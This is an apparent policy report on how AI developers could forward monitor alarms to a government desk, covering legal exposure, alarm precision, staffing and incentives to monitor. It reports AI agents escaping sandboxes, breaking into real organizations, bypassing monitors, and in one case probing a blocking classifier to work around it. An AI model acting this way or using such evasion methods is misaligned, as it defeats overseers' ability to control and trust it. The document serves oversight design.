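### Legal risks of sending an alert

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share no more than necessary. The first notice contains almost no personal data, but the logs may contain a lot. *Mandato* (2026) suggests recording fingerprints of sensitive details instead of the details themselves, so that the company can later prove what the details were without collecting personal data in bulk.

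Data protection law can also require a company to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a complete record. The design in *aiAuthZ* makes old contents permanently unreadable but keeps the fingerprints, so an auditor can still verify the sequence of events. A company should not be able to make contents unreadable while an alarm is under investigation.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when some online services can voluntarily give the contents of users' messages to the government, with an exception for life-threatening emergencies. It is not fully clear how the Act applies to conversations with AI agents. Starting with alarms from research and testing would avoid much of this problem, because logs from that work usually contain fewer customer messages.

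**Public records requests.** A journalist or competitor might use a public records law to ask a regulator for its alerts. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and reports from protected employees. The state must also limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The state's annual public report can't include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

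SB 53 exempts formal reports from public disclosure, but an automatic alert may not count as a formal report. If a legislature keeps alerts separate from reports, it would have to extend the exemption to alerts explicitly. The exemption should also cover copies that the state passes on. A federal agency that received a copy would have to apply the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential business information, though what qualifies can be disputed.

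**Lawsuits and enforcement.** An exemption from public records law may not stop a court from ordering disclosure. Hoefer's worry about candid reports also applies to alerts, because the exact time of an alert is especially good evidence of when a company could have known about a problem. However, plaintiffs could often get the same facts from the company's own logs, so the alert mainly makes those facts harder to lose.

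The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a sensible model. It keeps a company's report to CISA, and any drafts made solely for that report, out of court, but still allows the company's ordinary records as evidence. This approach has had little testing because the rule that would make the reports mandatory was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino. Whether a company should also get immunity from penalties is a separate question.

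Reporting can be both mandatory and confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes how European aviation law requires reports while removing identifying details and not punishing the people who report.

**Securities law.** A serious alarm could affect a company's share price, which will matter more as AI developers go public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. An alarm doesn't automatically require a public announcement, since most will be false or trivial. But shareholders could later compare the alarms with what the company told them about its safeguards. The recipient's staff would also have inside information, so they should not be allowed to trade shares in the companies they oversee.

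### Would a central store of AI failures attract spies?

A collection of alarms from every major developer would show which models had escaped, how they did it and which defenses had failed. Foreign intelligence services and criminals would want it. Attackers already target organizations that evaluate AI companies, as METR's experience in the spring of 2026 shows.

The store doesn't have to contain the most dangerous material. The first notices would leave out passwords and instructions for exploiting a flaw. Separate organizations could hold the notices, the sealed logs and the keys, so a thief would have to break into more than one of them to read a log. The recipient could also delete its copy of the evidence once it had closed the case and any legal hold had ended.

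A one-way connection would also prevent an intruder at the recipient from using the link to get into the company's network. Some secure facilities use hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The company could send alerts through such a device, and the recipient would ask its questions by telephone.

The information is already at risk inside the companies, as defenders of a central store can fairly argue. But someone with a year of even the short notices could work out when each company began testing a new model and how often that model misbehaved. The recipient should record who reads the notices and let most staff see those from only a few companies.

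Fear of leaks could also make companies less candid. *Beyond Predictable Paths* says that concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no formal system for verifying compliance. If AI companies can't trust the recipient with short notices, they are unlikely to cooperate when it asks for the logs.

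## Setting the alarm threshold and staffing the desk that receives it

Serious events are so rare among an AI company's runs that even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. A recipient can cope if software filters the alarms before people read them, and if only a short list of events justifies a call at night. On fairly optimistic assumptions, a desk serving ten large companies could then manage with about a dozen people, rather than the more than 400 it would need without the filter.

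### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 300,000 runs in a month, ten of which include a serious event. The company's monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises nine real alarms and about 3,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.3%.

In general, let b be the share of runs that are serious, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Then:

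precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on the ratio of f to b. Catching all ten serious runs instead of nine would raise precision only from 0.30% to 0.33%. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.003%, or nine false alarms in 300,000 runs. Safer agents would lower precision, because if the company had one serious event a month instead of ten, its analysts would still have to read 3,000 false alarms to find it.

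If an analyst needs two hours for each alarm and works 140 hours a month, handling the company's alarms would take 43 analysts. Each would read about 70 alarms a month and come across a real one roughly every five months. Some of them would probably become less alert.

The company could add a second check that uses slower, more expensive software to examine only what the first monitor flagged. If this check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 158 alarms remain.

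| | Monitor alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 9 | About 8 |
| False alarms | About 3,000 | About 150 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 5% |
| Serious events missed | 1 of 10 | About 2 of 10 |
| Analysts needed | 43 | 2 or 3 |
| Reading time per real event found | About 670 hours | About 40 hours |

This means missing about one more event a month. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff, since an analyst who sees a real alarm nearly every week should read more carefully, and 43 bored analysts would probably overlook one of the nine anyway.

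Two hours may not be enough to read a long run. Anthropic reports that the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs in its four break-ins. If a careful reading took eight hours, the company would need nine analysts with the second check and 172 without it.

### How the example compares with real figures

The example's rate of serious events, one in 30,000, is realistic for hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that broke into real organizations, out of 141,006 the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The company later found another such run outside that set.

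The monitor in the example is also about as good as one that Anthropic uses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It detects misuse by users, which may be easier or harder to spot than an agent exceeding its instructions. But the arithmetic is the same, and a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags.

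A cruder filter does much worse. In the first stage of Anthropic's wider search for signs of internet access, only about one flag in 1.3 million came from a serious run, assuming each of the seven serious runs filled one transcript.

The number of incidents across the industry is uncertain but large. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from late September, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including agents setting up message boards, escaping sandboxes and trying to bypass monitors. Many have not become public. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and the total includes failed attempts. Even so, reviewing 30,000 incidents at two hours each would take 36 analysts a year.

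Such totals also depend on what people count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) instead counts runs and covers only Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Its title refers to those nine runs as one incident. A desk that receives alarms from several companies should require them all to count runs and to group runs that have the same cause. Otherwise, a company that reports 19 actions may have had less trouble than a company that reports one incident.

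### Alarms from deliberate tests

Companies often test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and a successful test can set off thousands of alarms without putting anyone in danger. According to Mills, the published system card for Claude Opus 5.5 lists a 1.5% rate of attempts to escape a sandbox. Anthropic emphasized that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not finish the task without escaping.

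Other tests make it even more tempting for models to break out. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The rates are far lower in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal completions Anthropic monitored. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a completion is a single response and one run can contain many.

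| Setting | Behavior | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Claude Opus 5, including some evaluations | Tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests | Broke into a real organization | 0.004% of runs |
| Adversarial tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | Tried to escape a sandbox | 1.5% of runs |
| UK hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5 | Took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations | 21% of runs |
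| Siren tests of recent Claude models | Reached outside a weakened sandbox | 20% to 33% of cases |

Alarms from deliberate tests need their own count, separate from other alarms, with the number of test runs beside it. If a recipient added them all together, the company that tested its models hardest would look the most dangerous, and a drop in the total might mean only that a company had run fewer tests.

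Tests should not be fully exempt, because the Hugging Face breach began with a test. The company should register each test before it starts, including which systems the agents may attack, what misbehavior the testers hope to see and when the test will end. Alarms about the expected behavior would go into the statistics for tests. If an agent acted against a system that wasn't on the list, the desk would treat the alarm like any other.

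The list of permitted targets is essential. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so an alarm for going online would have sounded in every run, including the 34 without unsanctioned actions. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told its models they had no internet access, but it acknowledges that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. A monitor would therefore have had no list to compare the agents' targets with.

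A company has to register a test before running it, because "it was only a test" is an easy excuse afterward. The desk should also reject a registration that permits nearly everything. For OpenAI's test in June, "agents may attack the machines inside their own sandbox" would have been a reasonable entry, and it would not have covered the shared package server.

### Banks that report too much

American banks have reported suspicious customers to the government for decades, and they show what can happen when a company faces heavy penalties for failing to report and almost none for a false alarm. A bank generally has 30 days from detection to report a transaction of $5,000 or more that it suspects is connected to a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with around 300 employees. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial companies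 filed about 4.6 million of these reports. Police and other agencies can search them too, so FinCEN's staff don't have to read them all.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among those that tracked law enforcement follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry. The useful share is presumably higher, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, but finding each useful report still takes a lot of reading.

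The economist Előd Takáts explained how this can happen in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank watches transactions and forms a private estimate of how suspicious each one is. The bank can report a transaction or stay silent, but it can't prove to the government how strong its suspicion is. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and fines the bank for money laundering that it failed to report. In a simplified version, the bank reports a transaction when:

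p × F > c

A bank reports a transaction when pF > c, where p is the chance that the transaction is criminal and the government would fine the bank for missing it, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of leading to a fine. If the fine rises to $1 million, it reports anything above 0.01%. Nearly all the extra reports concern innocent customers, and they look the same to the government as the old ones.

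If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and a report no longer helps the government choose whom to investigate. With no fine, the bank has little reason to watch its customers. Reports are most informative when the fine is somewhere in between. Takáts also pointed out that after the United States toughened its rules in 2001, reports rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This fits the model, though prosecutors were also turning their attention to terrorism at the time.

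An AI company that chose its monitor's sensitivity under threat of a huge fine would face the same incentive. It could satisfy the law by forwarding thousands of weak alarms, which might hide one about a real break-in. But AI alarms have an advantage over the bank reports in the model, because software can attach the monitor's score to each alarm, so the desk could read the most suspicious ones first. The desk would have to check regularly that high-scoring alarms are real more often, since a worried company might score everything highly.

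Takáts suggested lowering the fines for failing to report and charging a small fee for each report, which would raise c, the cost of reporting, and discourage weak reports. A fee would work poorly for AI, because a company could avoid it by monitoring less.

### Fire services that stopped answering some alarms

British fire services have dealt with false alarms by no longer responding to every automatic alarm. The Scottish Fire and Rescue Service used to attend about 28,000 false alarms a year from automatic systems, usually with two engines. Since July 2023 it has responded to automatic alarms at most workplaces only if a person confirms a fire. The London Fire Brigade adopted a similar rule in October 2024 for most commercial buildings during the day, after finding that fewer than 1% of such alarms were caused by fires.

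Both services still respond to automatic alarms in places where people sleep, such as care homes. The alarms there may be no more accurate, but ignoring a real fire could kill many people. London also still responds at night, when there may be nobody in an office to check. An AI desk could copy both exceptions by accepting lower precision for alarms about agents that have access to dangerous systems or are running while the company's staff are asleep.

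A fire service that requires someone to confirm a fire can reasonably assume that no call means no fire, because a shop manager who sees flames has every reason to call. That rule is harder to copy for AI alarms, because an AI company may have reasons to stay silent about a break-in. If the company doesn't reply to an alarm, the desk should keep the alarm open.

### Severity, confidence, novelty and counts

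A threshold can use four kinds of information, and each would have treated the events of 2026 differently.

Severity is the most natural basis for an urgent alert. A report that an agent has taken administrator control of a shared server warrants a call even if the monitor is often wrong about such events. But dangerous events can look minor when they begin. OpenAI's June 27 alert was about a port sweep, which few people would have rated severe.

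A confidence threshold sends an alarm when the monitor's score passes a fixed value, such as 0.9. It is easy to automate and reduces the volume of alarms predictably, but a monitor can be very confident about something trivial. Scores are also hard to compare, because 0.9 from one company's monitor may mean the same as 0.6 from another's, and retraining can change what either means. The desk could instead ask each company for its 20 highest-scoring alarms of the day. This would keep the workload constant, but on a very bad day the desk might miss a real alarm ranked 21st.

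A severe alarm should go out even when the monitor's confidence is low, and a mild one only when it is very high. At a precision of 0.3%, the desk spends about 670 hours reading for every real event it finds. That time is well spent if the event is a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not if it is one incomplete visa application.

Scoring alarms for novelty would have flagged the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, which might have scored low on both severity and confidence because nobody had built a monitor for it. But every new model and test produces unfamiliar behavior, so most alarms about novel behavior will be harmless. Behavior can also become more worrying after it stops being new, as the message board had at OpenAI by June.

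Counts over time can reveal a gradual change that no single alarm would show. After the breach, OpenAI saw that a model had probed its surroundings more and more often during training. If a company usually has 20 minor alarms a week, and they are unrelated to one another, a week with 35 or more would happen by chance only about once in 12 years. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found in July attacked the same organization, in repeats of a single test. Counting distinct causes would prevent one faulty test from looking like a trend, but a count would still be too slow for an emergency.

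### A three-level scheme

These thresholds work best at different speeds, so a desk could receive alarms at three levels:

| Level | Contents | Timing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert | An agent enters an outside system without permission, takes administrator control of a shared server, or disables a monitor or obtains its credentials | As soon as the second check finishes, and within minutes | The desk calls the operator, day or night |
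| Daily summary | Failed or blocked attempts at any of these, other broken limits, and behavior the company has not seen before | Once a day, grouped by cause | An analyst reads it that day and compares it with other companies' summaries |
| Quarterly statistics | All other alarms, plus expected behavior in registered tests | Every three months | The desk looks for trends and unexplained changes |

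In the earlier example, the daily summary would report that the agent had opened the password file. When the agent used one of the passwords to log in to a forbidden server, the alarm would become urgent if the server belonged to someone else or the login gave the agent administrator control. OpenAI's port sweep would also have appeared first in a daily summary, but the compromised server on July 5 would have required an immediate alert.

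The visa applications are a harder case. The model reached a live government site, but it filled in a form open to anyone, so it did not enter a system without permission. Reporting them in a daily summary seems right.

An alarm should be able to move up a level, but it should move down only if the desk agrees. It would move up if the company's own staff found something worse, if the same cause produced five alarms in a day, or if the company missed its deadline to explain. Five is a guess, and the desk should change it after a few months of experience.

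To put the number of alarms in context, the quarterly statistics should also include how many runs the company monitored, how many alarms the second check removed, and how many of those removals a person later judged to be wrong. In California, large developers could send these statistics with the risk summaries they already send to Cal OES.

The scheme would make the staffing manageable. Suppose ten companies like the one in the example each have 158 alarms a month left after the second check, 20 of which belong on the immediate list. The desk would get six or seven urgent alerts a day in total and spend about 400 hours a month investigating.

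But the desk also has to be staffed when there are no alerts. Keeping one person there around the clock takes 730 hours a month, or slightly more than five full-time analysts. Having two people per shift would take ten or eleven, but it would be safer because a second alert may arrive while the first is still open. The remaining 1,380 alarms would appear as lines in the daily summaries, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take one more analyst. The total is about a dozen analysts, not counting managers or cover for extended leave.

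These numbers depend heavily on how well the second check works. If it removed only half the false alarms instead of 95%, each company would send about 1,500 a month, and a dozen people could not keep up with even the summaries.

### Who sets the threshold, and how a company could game it

A company knows its own systems best, but it should not make the final decision on the alarm threshold because it has an incentive to hide problems. A legislature is too slow to adjust the threshold. The law could define the few events that always require an immediate alert and let the desk set the threshold for everything else after consulting the companies. The desk's staff would have a reason not to ask for too many alerts, since they would have to read them all.

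The desk would also need to know about every change to a monitor's settings, including the innocent ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company is temporarily using a wider safety margin in its safeguards against misuse for hacking while it works to reduce false positives. When the company narrows the margin, the safeguards will probably flag less, even if users behave as before. Anyone who didn't know when the change happened could mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in users' behavior.

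A company that wanted to keep an alarm off the immediate list could do so without raising the cutoff. It could register a vague test that covers almost anything, describe a break-in as "unexpected network activity", or group many separate events under one cause, so that 40 alarms become a single line in a daily summary. The desk can limit this by writing the categories itself and occasionally reading the individual alarms behind a summary line.

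Flooding the desk would be harder to punish. A company could lower its threshold, forward thousands of trivial alarms and later say truthfully that the important one had been among them. It might do this cynically, or because its lawyers were nervous, as banks' lawyers probably are. The desk should be able to require a company to improve its filter when precision falls below an agreed level, perhaps 2%. The company would then have to show that the new filter still caught recorded examples of serious events, because otherwise it could raise precision just by sending fewer alarms.

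Agents can game a threshold too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes an early version of the model that was working on a code change when a classifier wrongly blocked it. The model ran the classifier itself and tested parts of its input until it found what was triggering the block, so that it could work around it. The agent was only trying to finish its task, but the same method would work on a correct alarm, so agents should not be able to run a copy of the monitor or the second check.

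The case also suggests that false alarms do harm beyond wasting analysts' time. When a monitor keeps blocking legitimate work, agents and engineers have a reason to look for ways around it.

### Who would read the alarms today

No government body is known to have staff ready to read AI alarms around the clock, though some have part of what they would need.

In California, the reporting portal belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES, the state's disaster agency. The center is a reasonable place for it because its staff deal with hacking and already share warnings with local governments. Cal OES also runs the California State Warning Center, whose staff answer calls day and night about emergencies such as chemical spills. The state therefore has a place to receive an urgent call and people who understand a compromised server, but it is unclear whether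 it has anyone who can interpret an agent's transcript. Cal OES does not say on the portal's page how many people read the reports or how soon.

The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 140 employees planned when the European Commission set out its structure in 2024, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. But only one of its five units was for AI safety, and others did work such as supporting research and encouraging companies to use AI. The Commission built the office to supervise companies over months and years. The office could probably find a dozen capable people to staff a desk, but they would have to leave their current work, and civil servants in Brussels do not usually work night shifts.

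The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models and has some of the US government's best technical expertise on AI, but it has been small. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. If an analyst costs $200,000 a year including overheads, a dozen would use about a quarter of that budget, and the 43 needed for one company with an unfiltered monitor would use most of it.

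NIST's plans for AI incidents so far consist of guidance for other organizations' response teams, which would help a desk that receives alarms but would not staff one. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, proposes one project to update NIST's advice on cyberattacks against AI systems and another to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunctions. In November, NIST added possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

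In the May slides, Raunak and Cihon's working definition of a misuse or malfunction incident required that the AI system had caused harm. Five months later, the federal guidance dropped that requirement for control incidents. An office that planned its staffing around the May definition would have expected far fewer cases.

A desk of a dozen people would probably be harder to staff than to fund. The people who can tell a strange but harmless transcript from a dangerous one mostly work at AI companies or at nonprofits like METR, and governments usually can't match the companies' salaries. A desk could train cybersecurity analysts instead, or borrow specialists for a year at a time. Borrowed staff shouldn't handle alarms from a company they recently worked for.

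### Using AI to sort the alarms

The second check will almost certainly be an AI model, because nothing else can read so much so quickly. Anthropic had identified three incidents among its 141,006 runs by the day after its review began. Human analysts spending two hours on each run would have needed about 2,000 analyst-months.

But an AI reader may make the same mistakes as the monitor, especially if the same company trained both. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of serious events, and either one can raise an alarm. Only 1% of serious events get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same events, in which case the second monitor adds expense without catching anything more.

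In Anthropic's most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior.

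The same investigation suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. A second reader could similarly see the agent's actions and the list of permitted targets, but not the agent's reasoning. However, the reasoning is sometimes the best evidence that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, so it would be safer to have one reader that sees it and another that doesn't, and to keep an alarm if either finds it serious. The desk would then get somewhat more false alarms.

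Using another developer's model should also make shared mistakes less likely, but the desk could not send one company's logs to a competitor's servers, so it would need a model it can run on its own machines. For some events, a simple program that compares network connections with the list of permitted targets would be better still, because arguments have no effect on it.

Published accuracy figures for AI monitors can hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured Claude's assessment of its own conversations against a stronger AI classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked would not lower the score. They do report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so the two kinds of monitor evidently don't miss all the same cases. An alarm desk would need people to label a set of serious cases themselves to find out how often both monitors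 miss them.

People should also read some of the alarms that the second check discards. Random samples would rarely help either, because only about one of the 2,850 alarms discarded each month in the example is real. An analyst would do better to start with the alarms on which two different AI readers disagreed, then read those that fell just short of the threshold.

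## Keeping developers willing to monitor

A desk can only sort the alarms that companies' monitors raise, and a company that has to forward every alarm has a reason to raise fewer. Researchers have studied the same problem in pollution control and corporate crime since the 1990s. Their work suggests that the worry is justified but that the law can do a lot about it. The law can require some monitoring and penalize a company much less for a problem its own monitor caught than for one somebody else found first. No public evidence yet shows an AI company cutting back its monitoring to avoid disclosure.

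### Three ways to have fewer alarms

A company could install fewer monitors, make them less sensitive, or avoid clearly recording what they find. An inspector would have to look in different places to detect each of these.

Installing fewer monitors lowers coverage, the share of agents' runs that a monitor watches. An inspector could estimate coverage by comparing the computing power that monitored agents use with the total for all the company's agents. A company can have gaps in coverage without trying to avoid disclosure. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored research runs less closely than internal coding work, and nothing suggests that it had that motive.

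If a company makes its monitors less sensitive, coverage stays the same but the number of alarms per thousand runs falls. That number can also fall because the agents are behaving better, or because their developers have made them more cautious, much as air traffic controllers left extra space between planes. To check whether a monitor has become less sensitive, someone can replay recorded incidents through the current version and see whether they still set it off. It would also be suspicious if several companies adjusted their monitors in the month before a forwarding rule took effect.

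Vague writing is harder to detect. The alarms keep arriving, but engineers call a break-in a "configuration issue", discuss it only by telephone, or ask lawyers to run the investigation so that the company can claim legal privilege. The signs are investigations that end without a stated cause and employees who know more than their files contain. Wei and Heim describe some car manufacturers responding similarly to federal investigators, denying that defects existed and using misleading or confusing language. One later recalled its vehicles for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety.

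Vague writing is probably the most tempting of the three, because the company still learns about the problem and can fix it, whereas removing a monitor keeps its own engineers from seeing the problem. An automatic alert doesn't prevent vague writing, and the responders' findings can be more useful than the alert, as they were on June 27. Hoefer points out that the federal guidance of October 2026 calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, but the guidance is voluntary, so a nervous company can skip them.

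A regulator can recognize any of these changes only if it knows what the company did before. It should therefore record each company's coverage and alarm rate for several months before forwarding begins.

### When monitoring pays

A simple model shows what the decision to monitor depends on. Suppose a problem exists with probability p. Monitoring costs c and reveals the problem if it exists. Outsiders then hear about it, which costs the company E, including legal fees, bad publicity and time spent answering questions. If the company doesn't monitor, the problem costs it H, for example in damage to its own systems. With probability r, someone else exposes the problem, and the company also pays a penalty F.

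The company expects to pay c + pE if it monitors and p(H + rF) if it doesn't. It therefore monitors when:

c < p(H + rF − E)

In the table, the amounts are in millions of dollars, p is 0.1, H is 20 and c is 1.

| Outside cost (E) | Chance of exposure (r) | Penalty (F) | Value of monitoring | Does the company monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 2.2 | Yes |
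| 25 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.7 | No |
| 25 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.5 | 40 | 1.5 | Yes |

With a penalty of $40 million and a 30% chance of exposure, the company stops monitoring once E reaches $22 million. At an E of $25 million, raising either the penalty to $60 million or the chance of exposure to 50% restores monitoring. American penalties are much smaller. With California's maximum of $1 million, monitoring at an E of $10 million would be worth $1.03 million, barely more than it costs.

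The example assumes that a company pays the penalty only if someone else exposes the problem. If the company has to pay the same penalty for problems it reports, a larger penalty discourages monitoring instead of encouraging it. If E is $5 million in other costs plus the full $40 million penalty, monitoring is worth minus $1.3 million, and doubling the penalty lowers that to minus $4.1 million. If the company instead pays 30% of the original penalty for a problem it reports, monitoring is worth $1.5 million, so the company monitors again. The size of the penalty matters less than the difference between what a company pays when it reports a problem and what it expects to pay if it doesn't monitor.

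The model leaves out a lot, including false alarms. Explaining 3,000 of them at $400 each would cost $1.2 million, enough to cancel the company's net gain from monitoring in the second row. A company can also choose how much to monitor, and it can monitor well but write vaguely, which lowers E without raising H. Monitoring rarely prevents all of the damage. The company also has to guess p and r, and people who have never seen a serious incident may guess too low.

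H includes only the company's own losses, so the model also leaves out most of what happened to Hugging Face or to Australia's government. A company could choose the amount of monitoring that best serves its own interests and still monitor far too little to protect others.

### Penalties that discourage a company from looking

Critics of corporate criminal liability have made a similar argument about crimes by employees. As Coffee (2022) summarizes it, harsh penalties may lead companies to monitor less and spend less on compliance, partly because discovering and reporting a crime then costs them far more.

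Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, worked out when liability discourages a company from monitoring its employees. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring reduces this liability by deterring some crimes, but increases it by producing evidence of the crimes that still occur. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

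*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government catches one in five violations, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches half of the violations, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore loses the company money whatever the size of the fine, and loses more as the fine grows. The paper also mentions a real securities firm, Princeton Newport, whose own trading records and taped telephone calls became evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

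One solution is to make monitoring a legal duty and fine only the companies that neglect it. If the fine they expect is twice the cost of proper monitoring, companies will monitor. But a company that did its duty would then pay nothing for the harm its business still caused, and would have too little reason to avoid risky work. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a penalty that starts high and falls, though never to zero, if the company monitors, investigates and reports. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and they may get it wrong. Arlen and Kraakman accept that risk because "even a poorly specified monitoring duty will induce some policing".

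The theory fits AI imperfectly. A broker who knows the firm records calls may behave better for fear of losing the job, but an AI agent has no job to lose. It may behave better if it detects the monitor, though that can just mean it misbehaves elsewhere. Monitoring prevents later incidents mainly if the company uses what it learns to repair the test environment or change the model. A company that ignores its alarms, as OpenAI largely did in May and June, gets the incriminating records without the benefit. Such a company could have an even stronger incentive to stop monitoring than in Arlen's example.

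Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found two advantages in letting offenders report their own violations. The government doesn't have to find those who report, and they face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. A company with a 30% chance of being caught and fined $40 million expects to pay $12 million. If the government charges slightly less than that for a voluntary report, the company should report, and the deterrent is almost as strong.

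This model assumes that offenders know what they have done, but AI companies often don't, as Anthropic's seven-month-old incident showed. A discount for reporting can persuade a company to disclose incidents it knows about, but it may not persuade the company to search its files for others.

### The company that audited itself and got a bill

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that have to search to find out whether they are breaking the law. Its example is the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the company's review.

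Regulators have difficulty setting one fine that encourages companies both to look for problems and to fix them. Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm. The regulator would detect it half the time if a company audit had left a paper trail, but only a fifth of the time otherwise. A fine of $20 million gives a company that knows about the leak the right incentive to fix it, because it expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't. But a company that never looked expects to pay only $4 million. Looking also makes a company more likely to pay for leaks that would cost too much to fix.

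Ideally, a regulator would fine companies more if they didn't investigate, so that the expected fine equals the harm whether or not they did. But regulators usually can't observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes.

The first is how the regulator found out. In the paper's example, the regulator catches 30% of companies that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. Among the companies it catches, it finds a revealing internal document at 70% of those that investigated and 20% of the others. The regulator can charge a low fine when it finds such a document and a high one when it doesn't. The paper sets these fines at one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but under its own probabilities the low fine must be one and a third times the harm. With that correction, every company's expected fine equals the harm it causes, whether or not it investigated.

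This idea would suit AI well. The log of a company's own monitor would serve as the revealing document. The fine would be low if a regulator learned of a break-in from the monitor's alert, and several times higher if the victim noticed first, as Hugging Face did. The alert would have to be about that particular break-in, or a company could get the discount just by running a monitor, even one that caught nothing important.

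The second substitute is for the company to disclose its own violations. But a company might disclose minor violations in the hope that the regulator will look less closely for serious ones. The regulator also must still be able to detect violations itself, even if most companies report theirs, because otherwise they would have no reason to report.

The third, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, raises the fine when the regulator finds a harm that the company would have fixed if it had known. OpenAI took its package server offline on the day it recognized the compromise, so it would presumably have acted earlier if it had known earlier. Under this rule, a company that missed such a compromise because it wasn't monitoring would pay more than one that had monitored.

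All three require a regulator to know roughly how much monitoring raises the chance of detection. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the first fines would be guesses, though even a rough difference between them would encourage companies to monitor.

### What aviation and environmental programs protect

Under one program, airlines routinely analyze data recorded automatically on ordinary flights, which can reveal, for example, that planes often descend too fast on the way into a particular airport. The law limits how the regulator, the FAA, can use this data. Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would stop participating unless it promised not to use the data to punish them.

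*Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (FAA, 2001) bars the agency, under section 13.401 of its regulations, from using data from an approved program to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA had proposed keeping the right to use the data when it ordered a remedy instead of a punishment, but it dropped this to follow Congress's direction.

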